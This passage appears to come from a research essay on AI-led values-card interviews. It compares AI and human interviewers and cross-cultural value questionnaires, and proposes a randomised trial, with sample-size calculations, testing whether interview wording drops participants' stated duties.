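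An interview summary should be safer than a writing suggestion, which arrives while the writer is still working out what to say. The participant sees the summary after she has sent her answer, so her own words are on record and she can compare the two. A change in style also doesn't necessarily mean a change in belief, so an Indian who describes a festival in an American manner may still believe what she did before.

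But the interview gives the model more control over the finished text. The participants in the experiment wrote their own essays with help, while an MGE participant can only ask for changes to the card the model writes.

The finding about effort may matter more for values cards than the one about style. If a model's wording suits Americans better, an Indian participant will have more to correct in every summary and again on the card. Someone doing a short paid task has little reason to spend another ten minutes on corrections. She could then approve an inaccurate card as readily as another participant approves an accurate one, because she is tired of correcting it. This goes beyond what Agarwal and colleagues measured, but a trial could test it by recording how many changes people in each country request and how many the model makes.

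### AI and human interviewers compared

Guven and colleagues describe their experiment as the first direct comparison of data from AI-led and human-led interviews. They randomly assigned 41 university students to a text chat with either a trained but non-expert human interviewer or a language model. Both kinds of interviewer used the same guide, which covered a time when the student needed help with academic work and got it, and a time when the student needed help but didn't ask. The interviews were in English, and the students knew whether their interviewer was a human or a language model.

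The AI interviews took about as long as the human ones. The AI asked more than twice as many questions, and its students wrote about 65% more text in total. Nearly every answer was on topic. Two coders rated how specific the answers were on a scale from 1 to 5, and Guven and colleagues found no reliable difference, though with so few students they could have missed a difference of up to three quarters of a point. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes the software and reports on the same experiment, gives average ratings of 3.8 for the human interviews and 3.5 for the AI ones. It calls the results promising but cautions that they don't show AI can replace expert interviewers.

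These are good results for a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough for the researchers to run on their own equipment. However, the measures wouldn't show that an interview had missed a duty. Irene's answer about whether her father is frightened at night is specific and on topic, and she could write a long paragraph about it. Her interview could score well on everything Guven and colleagues measured without ever reaching her reason for staying. Extra questions could help if one happened to be about what she owed him, but they could also lead her further from that reason.

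Only students in the AI group used the button to skip a question, and they used it 22 times. The AI asked far more questions, so they had more to skip, but people may also feel freer to refuse a machine than a person. If so, they might also feel freer to contradict it, which would be a point in MGE's favour, although refusing to answer is easier than arguing with a summary.

On the first day, the AI repeated questions and in one interview produced long off-topic passages. The researchers threw out that day's four AI interviews and revised the system. Faults like these are easy to notice, but a well-written summary that replaced a duty with a feeling would probably have stayed in the data. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026), an experience report, lists summaries that omit relevant details among the risks, along with shallow follow-up questions and misunderstood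 answers, but doesn't estimate how often they occur.

### Interviews in 70 languages

AI interviewers have already worked on a far larger scale than the 2023 trial. Anthropic built one on its Claude models and first tested it on 1,250 professionals, according to its *Societal Impacts*. It then used the tool to interview Claude users in 159 countries and 70 languages, and published the results in *What 81,000 people want from AI*. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports that 80,508 people took part within seven days. A model can clearly hold interviews in dozens of languages, but it is harder to say whether it could write a faithful values card in each of them.

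The project had a different purpose. Its questions were about what people want from AI, whether they have got it and what they fear. One question was "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Claude then sorted the answers by what people most wanted. A woman who has to look after her mother might wish for help with the care, and Claude would sort her answer by that wish. This is reasonable in a study of wishes, but it tells us little about how a language model handles duties when it interviews people.

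The Next Web reports that only 1% of respondents didn't come up with a vision. Nearly everyone in the MGE trial ended up with a values card. People are good at giving answers in the requested form, so a high completion rate is weak evidence that the form suits them.

Anthropic says the tool interviews people in their own language and looks for themes in the answers, while researchers work with it throughout to validate and interpret the findings. For a values card, researchers would have to check individual words. A Filipino participant might say that she supports her parents because of *utang na loob*, a debt of gratitude that a child may never finish repaying. If the model writes "gratitude" on an English card, the card leaves out her sense that she owes them a debt.

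A researcher who saw only the English card would have no reason to question it. Translating it back into Filipino wouldn't help much, because "gratitude" translates easily in both directions. Someone who reads Filipino would have to compare the card with what the interviewee typed. Nobody could do that for every card in 70 languages, but checking a few dozen per language might be enough to show whether words like this regularly lose their sense of obligation in translation.

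### What models know about other people's duties

A model will write better cards in Manila or Lagos if it can roughly describe what people there think they owe one another. One way to test that ability is to compare the model's answers to a survey with those of people in the country. The result depends partly on what the testers count as a value.

*PLURAL* (2026) is a dataset for aligning models with values from around the world. It starts from 59 groups of questions in the Integrated Values Surveys, which combine the World Values Survey with its European counterpart, and keeps only the groups about normative beliefs. Following the psychologist Milton Rokeach, it counts lasting standards for how people ought to behave as values, so the commandment against killing is a value as it stands. MGE does nearly the opposite, since it looks for what lies beneath a rule.

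But Rokeach's scheme puts basic truths that people hold on faith in a separate category. The belief that God gave the commandment would presumably belong there, and the filter removes questions of that kind. A model aligned with the data could therefore learn that many people think killing is wrong (the force of the duty) without learning why they think so (its ground).

How questions are asked matters for models too. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026) tests them with standard questionnaires, with questions about particular situations, and with a request to list three to five principles or social norms on a topic. A model might list filial duties correctly and then leave them out of its answer when a user describes a sick father and a job abroad. The questions about situations seem the most relevant to a values-card interviewer, since participants talk about situations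 and seldom recite norms.

Neither these tests nor the older results settle whether a model released in late 2026 would make a fair interviewer. The MGE trial used GPT-4 in 2023, and Agarwal and colleagues published their experiment in 2024. Newer models may well understand *utang na loob* better, and they would probably avoid some of the cruder misreadings in the Christian woman's interview. But a model could define the term correctly and still write "gratitude" if its instructions told it to look for what feels meaningful. A model that has learned that Filipinos often feel this debt could also make the opposite mistake, and might put the debt on the card of a woman who had been trying to say that she resents her family's demands. Whoever runs a trial will have to test the model with the prompts it will use, and test again when either changes.

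### The advantages of a model

None of this shows that human interviewers would do better. The people who interviewed Babaji and Amy didn't always help them explain their reasoning, and nobody can find out what those interviewers would have asked on another day or how Babaji would have replied to someone else.

Part of that is easy to find out with a model. A researcher could give it the Christian woman's first message a hundred times, count how many of its replies mention God's law and how many tell her what she values, then change one line of the prompt and repeat the test. The counts would show where the model tends to lead people who open with a commandment, though only she could show how she would have answered. A researcher can also have the model write new cards from old transcripts without contacting anyone again.

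It is hard to repeat an interview exactly. Guven and colleagues used a setting that adds some randomness to the wording of follow-up questions, so the same answer could lead to different questions on different runs. They also point out that companies update their models without announcement and sometimes withdraw them. Their own model ran locally and its weights are public, so other researchers can use the same one. To repeat the 2023 trial, someone would need the omitted prompts and GPT-4 as it was at the time.

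A model can also ask everybody the same question, though MGE doesn't take full advantage of this because GPT-4 improvises. Guven and colleagues had people write the main questions in advance and let the model add only follow-ups and some rewording. One of those main questions could be about what the participant owes and to whom, so the model wouldn't have to come up with it. But their system skips a main question if the model judges that an earlier answer has already covered it, and this would need watching. If Irene had said she would do anything for her father, the model might decide that she had already answered a question about whether she had to stay.

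A language model is also cheaper than a human interviewer. Klingefjord and colleagues estimate that each participant requires about 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that a language model processes. A team with a modest budget could hold thousands of interviews in languages none of its members speak, but it would still have to pay speakers of those languages to check the cards.

A hundred human interviewers would have different biases, some of which would cancel out. A single model has the same biases in every interview, so if it tends to restate duties as feelings, a larger sample will only produce more cards with that fault. But a consistent fault is easier to notice than one that varies by interviewer, and changing the prompt might fix it for everyone.

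## Changing the interview and testing whether it steers

Changing the questions in a values-card interview takes an afternoon of prompt editing, but finding out whether the change has helped takes much longer. Psychologists have some experience of this, having rebuilt two well-known questionnaires about values and morality after the first versions worked badly for some respondents.

### From rating values to recognising people

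In Shalom Schwartz's 1992 survey, people rate more than fifty abstract values as guiding principles in their lives. A typical item is "SOCIAL JUSTICE", followed by a short explanation in brackets. In *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, Schwartz (2023) says that people with little or no education find the survey hard to answer.

He and his colleagues therefore wrote a second survey, the Portrait Values Questionnaire, which describes people instead of naming values. One portrait begins, "It is important to him to be rich." Respondents say how much this person is like them, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and nobody tells them that the questions are about values. The researchers simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item.

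Schwartz (2021) explains in *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* that rating abstract values, as the older survey requires, only works if people have consciously put their values into words. Portraits require them only to recognise a value in somebody else. The question "What do you pay attention to when you choose?" seems closer to the older survey, since the participant has to look inward and produce a list. Irene, the invented eldest daughter, did that rather badly. She might have recognised herself at once in a sentence about a woman who stayed because caring for her father was hers to do.

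Even the direction of the comparison may matter. Schwartz has people compare the portrait with themselves because the reverse could bring to mind dozens of their own characteristics that the portrait doesn't mention. He adds in a footnote that this may be less true of immigrants and rural people in Europe than of other Europeans, which would mean that the wording might affect some groups more than others, and he suggests an experiment with the question reversed.

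In *Extending the cross-cultural validity of the theory of basic human values*, Schwartz, Melech and colleagues (2001) tested the portraits on 3,210 people in South Africa, 5,867 in Italy and 840 Ugandan schoolgirls. They checked whether the ten values in Schwartz's theory were related as it predicts in each place, with tradition, for example, close to conformity and far from novelty. The pattern was similar everywhere, though less clear among Black South Africans and the Ugandan girls, for whom a few of the values were hard to tell apart. Schwartz reports that it was still much clearer than the pattern the older survey had produced in those countries.

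Israeli students also answered both instruments. Their scores on the two correlated at 0.67 for security but only 0.44 for conformity, the value that includes honouring one's parents. This is probably partly because the conformity items weren't very consistent even with one another. Still, the two formats gave somewhat different measures of how much these students cared about obedience and respect for elders.

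In a later comparison, Schwartz counted how often each instrument separated all ten values. The older survey did so in 30% of samples, a 40-item set of portraits in 44%, and a 21-item set in 79%. The portraits made the task easier, though not equally easy for everyone. The 21-item set can't be credited with all of the improvement, because its samples came from the European Social Survey, with over a thousand people each and in relatively rich countries. Schwartz says that values separate better in large samples and richer countries.

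The portraits also did little to capture duties, because they describe what is important to someone, not whether she is bound to do it. Schwartz defines conformity as holding back from actions likely to upset others or break social expectations, but Irene stayed with her father when almost everyone around her expected her to go. Psychologists who study duties to parents often use separate measures of filial piety. *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of instruments, counts 13 articles on these measures.

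### A moral questionnaire for 25 populations

The other rebuilt instrument comes from moral foundations theory, which holds that people everywhere build their moralities from a few basic concerns such as care, loyalty and purity. In half of the original questionnaire, respondents rated how "relevant to your thinking" various considerations were when they decided whether something was right or wrong. That is quite close to asking what people pay attention to when they choose.

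In *Morality Beyond the WEIRD*, Atari, Haidt and colleagues dropped the relevance questions from the second version of the questionnaire because they made the scores less consistent, and because some researchers had confused matters by using only that half. Their account doesn't suggest that the format hid people's duties. But their decision is a warning that what people say they consider may not match what they judge to be right.

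They also replaced "agree" and "disagree" with a scale from "does not describe me at all" to "describes me extremely well", partly because survey researchers had found problems with agree/disagree answers. They split fairness in two, since a person can want hard workers to earn more without wanting everyone to have the same.

The team began with 116 statements and tried them on people in India and the United States, who could flag unclear ones. They tested the remaining 90 in those countries and in Iran, where the first questionnaire had fitted particularly badly. Economic sanctions prevented them from paying the Iranian participants, so they stopped at 100 people there instead of the planned 200. After a round in the United States, Ecuador and China, they tested 50 statements in 19 more countries and kept 36.

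This is far more testing than the values-card interview has had. The researchers wrote the statements, though, so testing could not have added a duty that none of them thought of, whereas an MGE participant can bring up anything she likes. The statement closest to Irene's case is "I think obedience to parents is an important virtue", which counts towards a score for authority, but Irene isn't obeying her father, who can hardly speak.

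Atari and colleagues also deliberately included many statements about emotion, such as "It pains me when I see someone ignoring the needs of another human being." This was reasonable, because in their theory moral judgments mostly come from quick intuitions. But it means that even a questionnaire designed for use across cultures can include a statement about a feeling where someone else would have written one about an obligation.

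The new version predicted people's answers on related questionnaires better than the old one, explaining an average of 37% of the variation compared with 30%. However, 82% of the people in that comparison were in the United States. The large study also used online panels, and its questionnaires in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa were in English, so it would mostly have missed the villagers who described themselves so differently from Kenyan students.

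### Do people understand the same question?

A values-card interview could borrow three kinds of check from survey research.

In *cognitive interviewing*, researchers give a draft question to a small number of people and ask how they understood it and how they arrived at their answer. Participants might think aloud while answering or restate the question in their own words afterwards. This is worth doing with about twenty people from each group before any trial. If several of them thought "What do you pay attention to when you choose?" was asking how carefully they make decisions, no statistical analysis of the finished cards would reveal that. Testing a questionnaire on 11-year-olds shows that they can follow the words, but people who can follow the words may still interpret the question differently.

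Translation checks test whether meaning changes between languages, usually by *back-translation*, in which one person translates the question and another, who hasn't seen the original, translates it back. Schwartz requires at least three bilingual people for translations of his instruments. He typically comments on about half the items in a new translation and usually approves it only after three or more rounds. The European version has notes for translators on single words. According to the German social science institute GESIS, one explains that "care for" means "look after", a distinction Irene's card would also need.

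MGE would be harder to check because the chatbot improvises its follow-up questions. Translators can approve the fixed questions and the two prompts in advance, but someone would also have to read a sample of real conversations in each language. That reader would need to check the new wording as closely as the old, because a literal translation of "Did anyone have a claim on you?" could sound like a question about debts or a lawsuit.

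After collecting the answers, researchers run the third check, *measurement invariance*, to test whether the same score means the same thing in different groups. They usually do this in three steps. *Configural* invariance means the same questions belong together in each country. *Metric* invariance means each question is equally sensitive to the attitude behind it in each country. *Scalar* invariance means, in addition, that people with the same attitude tend to give the same answer wherever they live.

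A questionnaire with metric but not scalar invariance is like a pair of bathroom scales that both show an extra kilogram as a kilogram, though one reads two kilograms when nobody is standing on it. Either scale will tell you whether you have gained weight, but if two people use different scales, you can't rely on the readings to tell who is heavier. Similarly, researchers can use the questionnaire to study how values relate to behaviour within each country, but the national averages may not be comparable.

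Both rebuilt questionnaires had some trouble here. *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* describes earlier studies of the 21 portraits, which could distinguish only seven values and found metric but not scalar invariance for them. A newer, longer set does better in some respects. Schwartz and Cieciuch report in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* that it reliably measures 15 of 19 values in the vast majority of groups. However, reliability within a group doesn't guarantee that scores are comparable between groups.

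Atari and colleagues tested the moral foundations questionnaire with a method that allows up to 25% of the quantities it estimates to differ between countries. For the starting points of the questions, the figure was 5.3% for care and 24.6% for loyalty, which both passed, and 39.5% for purity, which failed. The worst purity statement was that the human body should be treated like a temple. Atari and colleagues advise caution in comparing countries on purity, the foundation on which they also seemed to differ most.

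Values cards are pieces of text, so researchers can't apply this test to them directly, but the same problem arises. Suppose 30% of the cards in Bangalore name the person to whom a duty is owed, compared with 15% in Chicago. The participants might differ, or the coders in Bangalore might be more likely to see a duty in an ambiguous line. Researchers could check by giving both sets of coders the same fifty transcripts, in translation, and comparing their verdicts.

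### New questions and their risks

The easiest change is to ask for the participant's own reason first and keep a record of it. The chatbot could ask, "Think of an important decision about your family or your work. What did you do, and why?" It would store the answer word for word and show it again beside the finished card. The first answer may be a slogan, which Klingefjord and colleagues want to get past, and someone who has written "family comes first" may feel she has to defend it. These drawbacks seem acceptable, because without a record nobody can tell what the rest of the interview changed.

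The chatbot also needs a question for which a duty is a natural answer. It could ask, "What did the situation require of you? Did anyone have a claim on you?" Irene would have said that her father did. This is the riskiest of the changes, because a woman who stayed with her father only out of love may agree, when asked, that he had a claim on her. Her card would then state a duty she had never felt, and a chatbot could use it to tell another daughter what she owes.

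The risk of steering is probably greater for people whose families already tell them what they owe. If a woman types her answers in the same room as her mother-in-law, a question about others' claims on her encourages her to give the answer her family approves of. Wainryb and Turiel criticize researchers who mistake elders' views for everyone's, and that criticism would then apply more to the new interview than to the old one.

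A more balanced question would reduce the risk without removing it: "Was this something you had to do, something you wanted to do, both, or neither?" The chatbot could shuffle the options. If the participant says she had to, it could ask whether she would have had to even if she hadn't wanted to. Someone who had really been describing her affection could easily say no. The chatbot should ask about wanting as readily as about having to, so that people don't learn that it is looking for obligations.

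The interviewer should also accept "I had no choice" as an answer. It could then ask, "What made it so that there was no choice?" instead of pressing for a criterion. Suresh, the accountant whose mother moved in after his father's funeral, might answer that a mother lives with her son. Other people say they had no choice because they had no money, or because a husband would have hit them. Recording poverty or coercion as a duty would be a worse mistake than recording Suresh's duty as a feeling.

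So the answer needs a follow-up, such as "If nobody could have blamed you or punished you, would you still have done it?" Irene would say yes, because her father would still be ill. But someone under threat may not feel safe enough to answer honestly. If a person mentions violence, the chatbot should stop collecting values and offer help.

### Extra lines and a second card

The card could have two optional lines, one for the person the duty is owed to and one for the people it binds. On Irene's card, they might read "OWED TO my father" and "BINDS the eldest child, in families like mine". The model would fill them in using only what the participant had said, and the card-writing prompt would include an instruction to leave them blank on most cards.

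Language models, like people filling in forms, tend to put something in every blank. The "binds" line could also lead people to claim more than they meant. If the chatbot asks Irene whom her duty binds, she may say all eldest children when she had meant only herself. "Only me, as far as I know" should be an acceptable entry.

The extra lines would also make cards harder to merge, and Klingefjord and colleagues could fairly object that a graph full of nearly identical cards is less useful. To address this, the software could merge only the attentional policies, as it does now, and keep each optional line with the person who wrote it.

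Finally, the chatbot could write two cards and let the participant choose, which would make the last step a recognition task, like Schwartz's portraits. Irene would see "Loving Presence" beside "Care Owed to a Father" and could take either, reject both, or combine them. She would probably combine them. Her approval would mean more than approval did in the 2023 trial, because she would have seen an alternative.

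But the cards themselves can bias the choice. If GPT-4's successor writes well about closeness and stiffly about obligation, people may choose the closeness card for its prose. The cards should be about equally long, in random order and without labels. Putting love and duty on separate cards can also suggest that they conflict.

None of this would help much if the chatbot kept telling participants what they value after each answer. The simplest fix is for it to quote their words back to them or say nothing.

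### A randomised test

It is still a guess that these changes are needed. The experiment below is a new proposal that nobody has run, and someone with more fieldwork experience could no doubt improve it.

The test would take place in at least two countries, such as the United States and India, with three groups in each: graduates in a large city, people without a degree in the same city, and people in villages or small towns. Each group should include younger and older women and men. Participants would use the language they speak at home, and those who find typing difficult could speak their answers.

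Everyone would first answer the open question about an important decision. Two coders in each country would then mark whether the answer states a duty and which of a duty's four parts (ground, scope, addressee and force) it mentions. Once the answers were coded, a computer would randomly assign each person to one of two interviews, so that both had a similar share of people who had stated a duty. The coding would delay the interview by a few days, and some people won't come back. They would drop out before being assigned, so their absence wouldn't bias the comparison between interviews.

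One interview would use MGE's central question, "What did you pay attention to when you chose?" The other would ask what the situation required and whether anyone had a claim on the participant. Everything else should be the same, including the model, the number of questions and the rule against summaries. Comparing the present interview with one that has all the improvements wouldn't show which change had caused a difference in the results.

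A model would then write two cards from every transcript, one using MGE's prompt and the other using a prompt that includes the optional lines and forbids anything the participant hadn't said. Combined with the two question wordings, this gives four kinds of card without recruiting more participants. Matching to earlier participants' cards would have to be switched off, since it could replace either card with someone else's.

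Each participant would first see one of the two cards, chosen at random, and could approve or edit it as in the 2023 trial. Then she would see the other card and say which she preferred, if either.

Four outcomes would matter:

- Coders who don't know which interview or prompt produced a card would compare it with the participant's first answer and mark which of the four parts had gone. They would do this both before and after her edits. They would also mark any duty on the card that wasn't in her first answer.
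- The participant's choice between the two cards would show whether she cared about the difference.
- A week later, she would see her first answer and her chosen card side by side and say whether the card gave her reason, whether it left something out, and whether she had changed her mind.
- A language model would answer a fixed set of messages, such as the one from the user with a job offer in Singapore and a father who has had a stroke, using each card in turn. Raters would judge whether the advice differed. Since models vary their replies anyway, the right comparison is with the differences between several replies under the *same* card.

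If a model gives the user in Singapore the same advice whether the card records Irene's duty or only her sense of calm, losing the duty matters much less in practice. Irene could still object that the card misrepresents her.

### How many people it would take

The calculation should use a single main outcome. The addressee is a good candidate because coders can usually agree on whether a card identifies who is owed something. Among people who named an addressee in their first answer, the addressee might remain on 60% of cards after the duty wording and 45% after the attention wording. No trial has measured either percentage, so pilot results should replace these assumptions.

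The convention is to accept a 5% chance of finding a difference when there isn't one, counting both directions, and to want an 80% chance of finding it when there is. Those choices correspond to the numbers 1.96 and 0.84. The average of the two percentages is 52.5%, and the number of people needed for each wording is:

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.525 × 0.475) + 0.84 × √(0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55)]² ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)²

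n = [1.96 × 0.706 + 0.84 × 0.698]² ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 173

That makes 346 people in one country. The 2023 trial had 500, so a study of this size is well within reach.

A difference between countries takes many more. Suppose the duty wording raises the figure from 45% to 60% in India but makes no difference in the United States, where it is 60% either way. The quantity of interest is now a difference between two differences. It depends on four percentages, each with its own margin of error, so the errors of all four go into the sum:

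n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55 + 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.40) ÷ 0.15²

n = 7.84 × 0.9675 ÷ 0.0225 ≈ 337

That is about 340 people in each of four cells (two wordings in two countries), or 1,360 in total. This is about four times as many as the simpler question needs, which may be why claims about culture so often rest on studies too small to test them.

All 1,360 participants must have named an addressee at the start. If only 40% of people do, the researchers would need first answers from 3,400. They would need some participants who didn't name one anyway, to test whether the duty wording attributes duties to people who don't hold them.

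Careless coding would increase the required sample further. If coders get one card in ten wrong in each direction, a true rate of 60% is measured as 58% and a true rate of 45% as 46%. The gap shrinks from 15 points to 12, and the simpler comparison needs about 271 people for each wording instead of 173. Training the coders properly would cost less than recruiting the extra 200 or so participants.

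Even the larger study would give only rough estimates for each group within a country. With three groups, each would have about 113 people for each wording, and the margin of error on the difference between wordings would be about 13 points either way. A measured effect of 15 points among Indian villagers might really be 2 or 28. A study meant mainly to compare villagers with graduates would be better designed around that comparison, perhaps in one country.

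### Reading the results

The table gives the pattern that would support each conclusion. "Later messages" are the ones participants write during the interview, after their first answer.

| Conclusion | What the researchers would find |
|---|---|
| The questions steer people away from duties | After the attention wording, people who began with a duty mention it less in their later messages. Both prompts then leave it off the card, and a week later many say their reason is missing. |
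| The interview translates duties faithfully | Cards keep the parts of the duty about equally often after either wording, at a high rate, and people shown both cards have no strong preference for the duty card. |
| Only the card writer is at fault | Later messages keep the duty after either wording. MGE's prompt drops it from the card, and the other prompt keeps it. |
| There is no cultural difference | The wording has about the same effect in both countries, whether that effect is large or zero. |
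| The duty wording pushes people | People who began without a duty get cards that state one, and a week later they reject it. |

If the researchers had only a 15-point gap between the two interviews, a defender of MGE could say that the duty wording had suggested obligations people didn't have in mind, and a critic could say that the attention wording had led people to leave out obligations they did have in mind. Both could be partly right. To see how much of each had happened, the researchers would need to compare the interviews with the first answers each person wrote beforehand.

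With 173 people for each wording, an observed difference of exactly zero would still be compatible with a true gap of about 10 points in either direction. The same is true of a zero difference between countries with 340 people in each cell. The researchers should therefore say in advance how small a gap they would regard as unimportant. The interview could also show no cultural difference and still be inadequate, for example if it lost half of all duties in both countries.

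The week's delay is meant to distinguish steering from a real change of mind. Someone who no longer believes in a duty should be able to look at her first answer and say so. But a week may be too short, and people like to seem consistent, so a few longer conversations with participants who dropped a duty would be more useful than extra numerical precision.

Mixed results are most likely. The attention wording might lose whom a duty is owed to but keep how binding it is, or lose duties to parents but keep those to God. It might affect Americans without a degree more than Indian graduates, given what Stephens and her colleagues found about choice and class. In that case it would be sensible to change the interview for everybody, because a chatbot that used a participant's country or schooling to guess which questions she needed would make the mistake the experiment had exposed.

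Anyone with access to old transcripts that contain duties could first run a smaller study, using both card-writing prompts on each transcript. This would require no new participants and far fewer transcripts, because the two prompts would be compared on the same ones. If one prompt keeps the addressee in 60% of cards and the other in 45%, and their results differ on a quarter of the transcripts, about 85 transcripts would be enough. The study would test only the card writer, and only on duties that had survived the interview.
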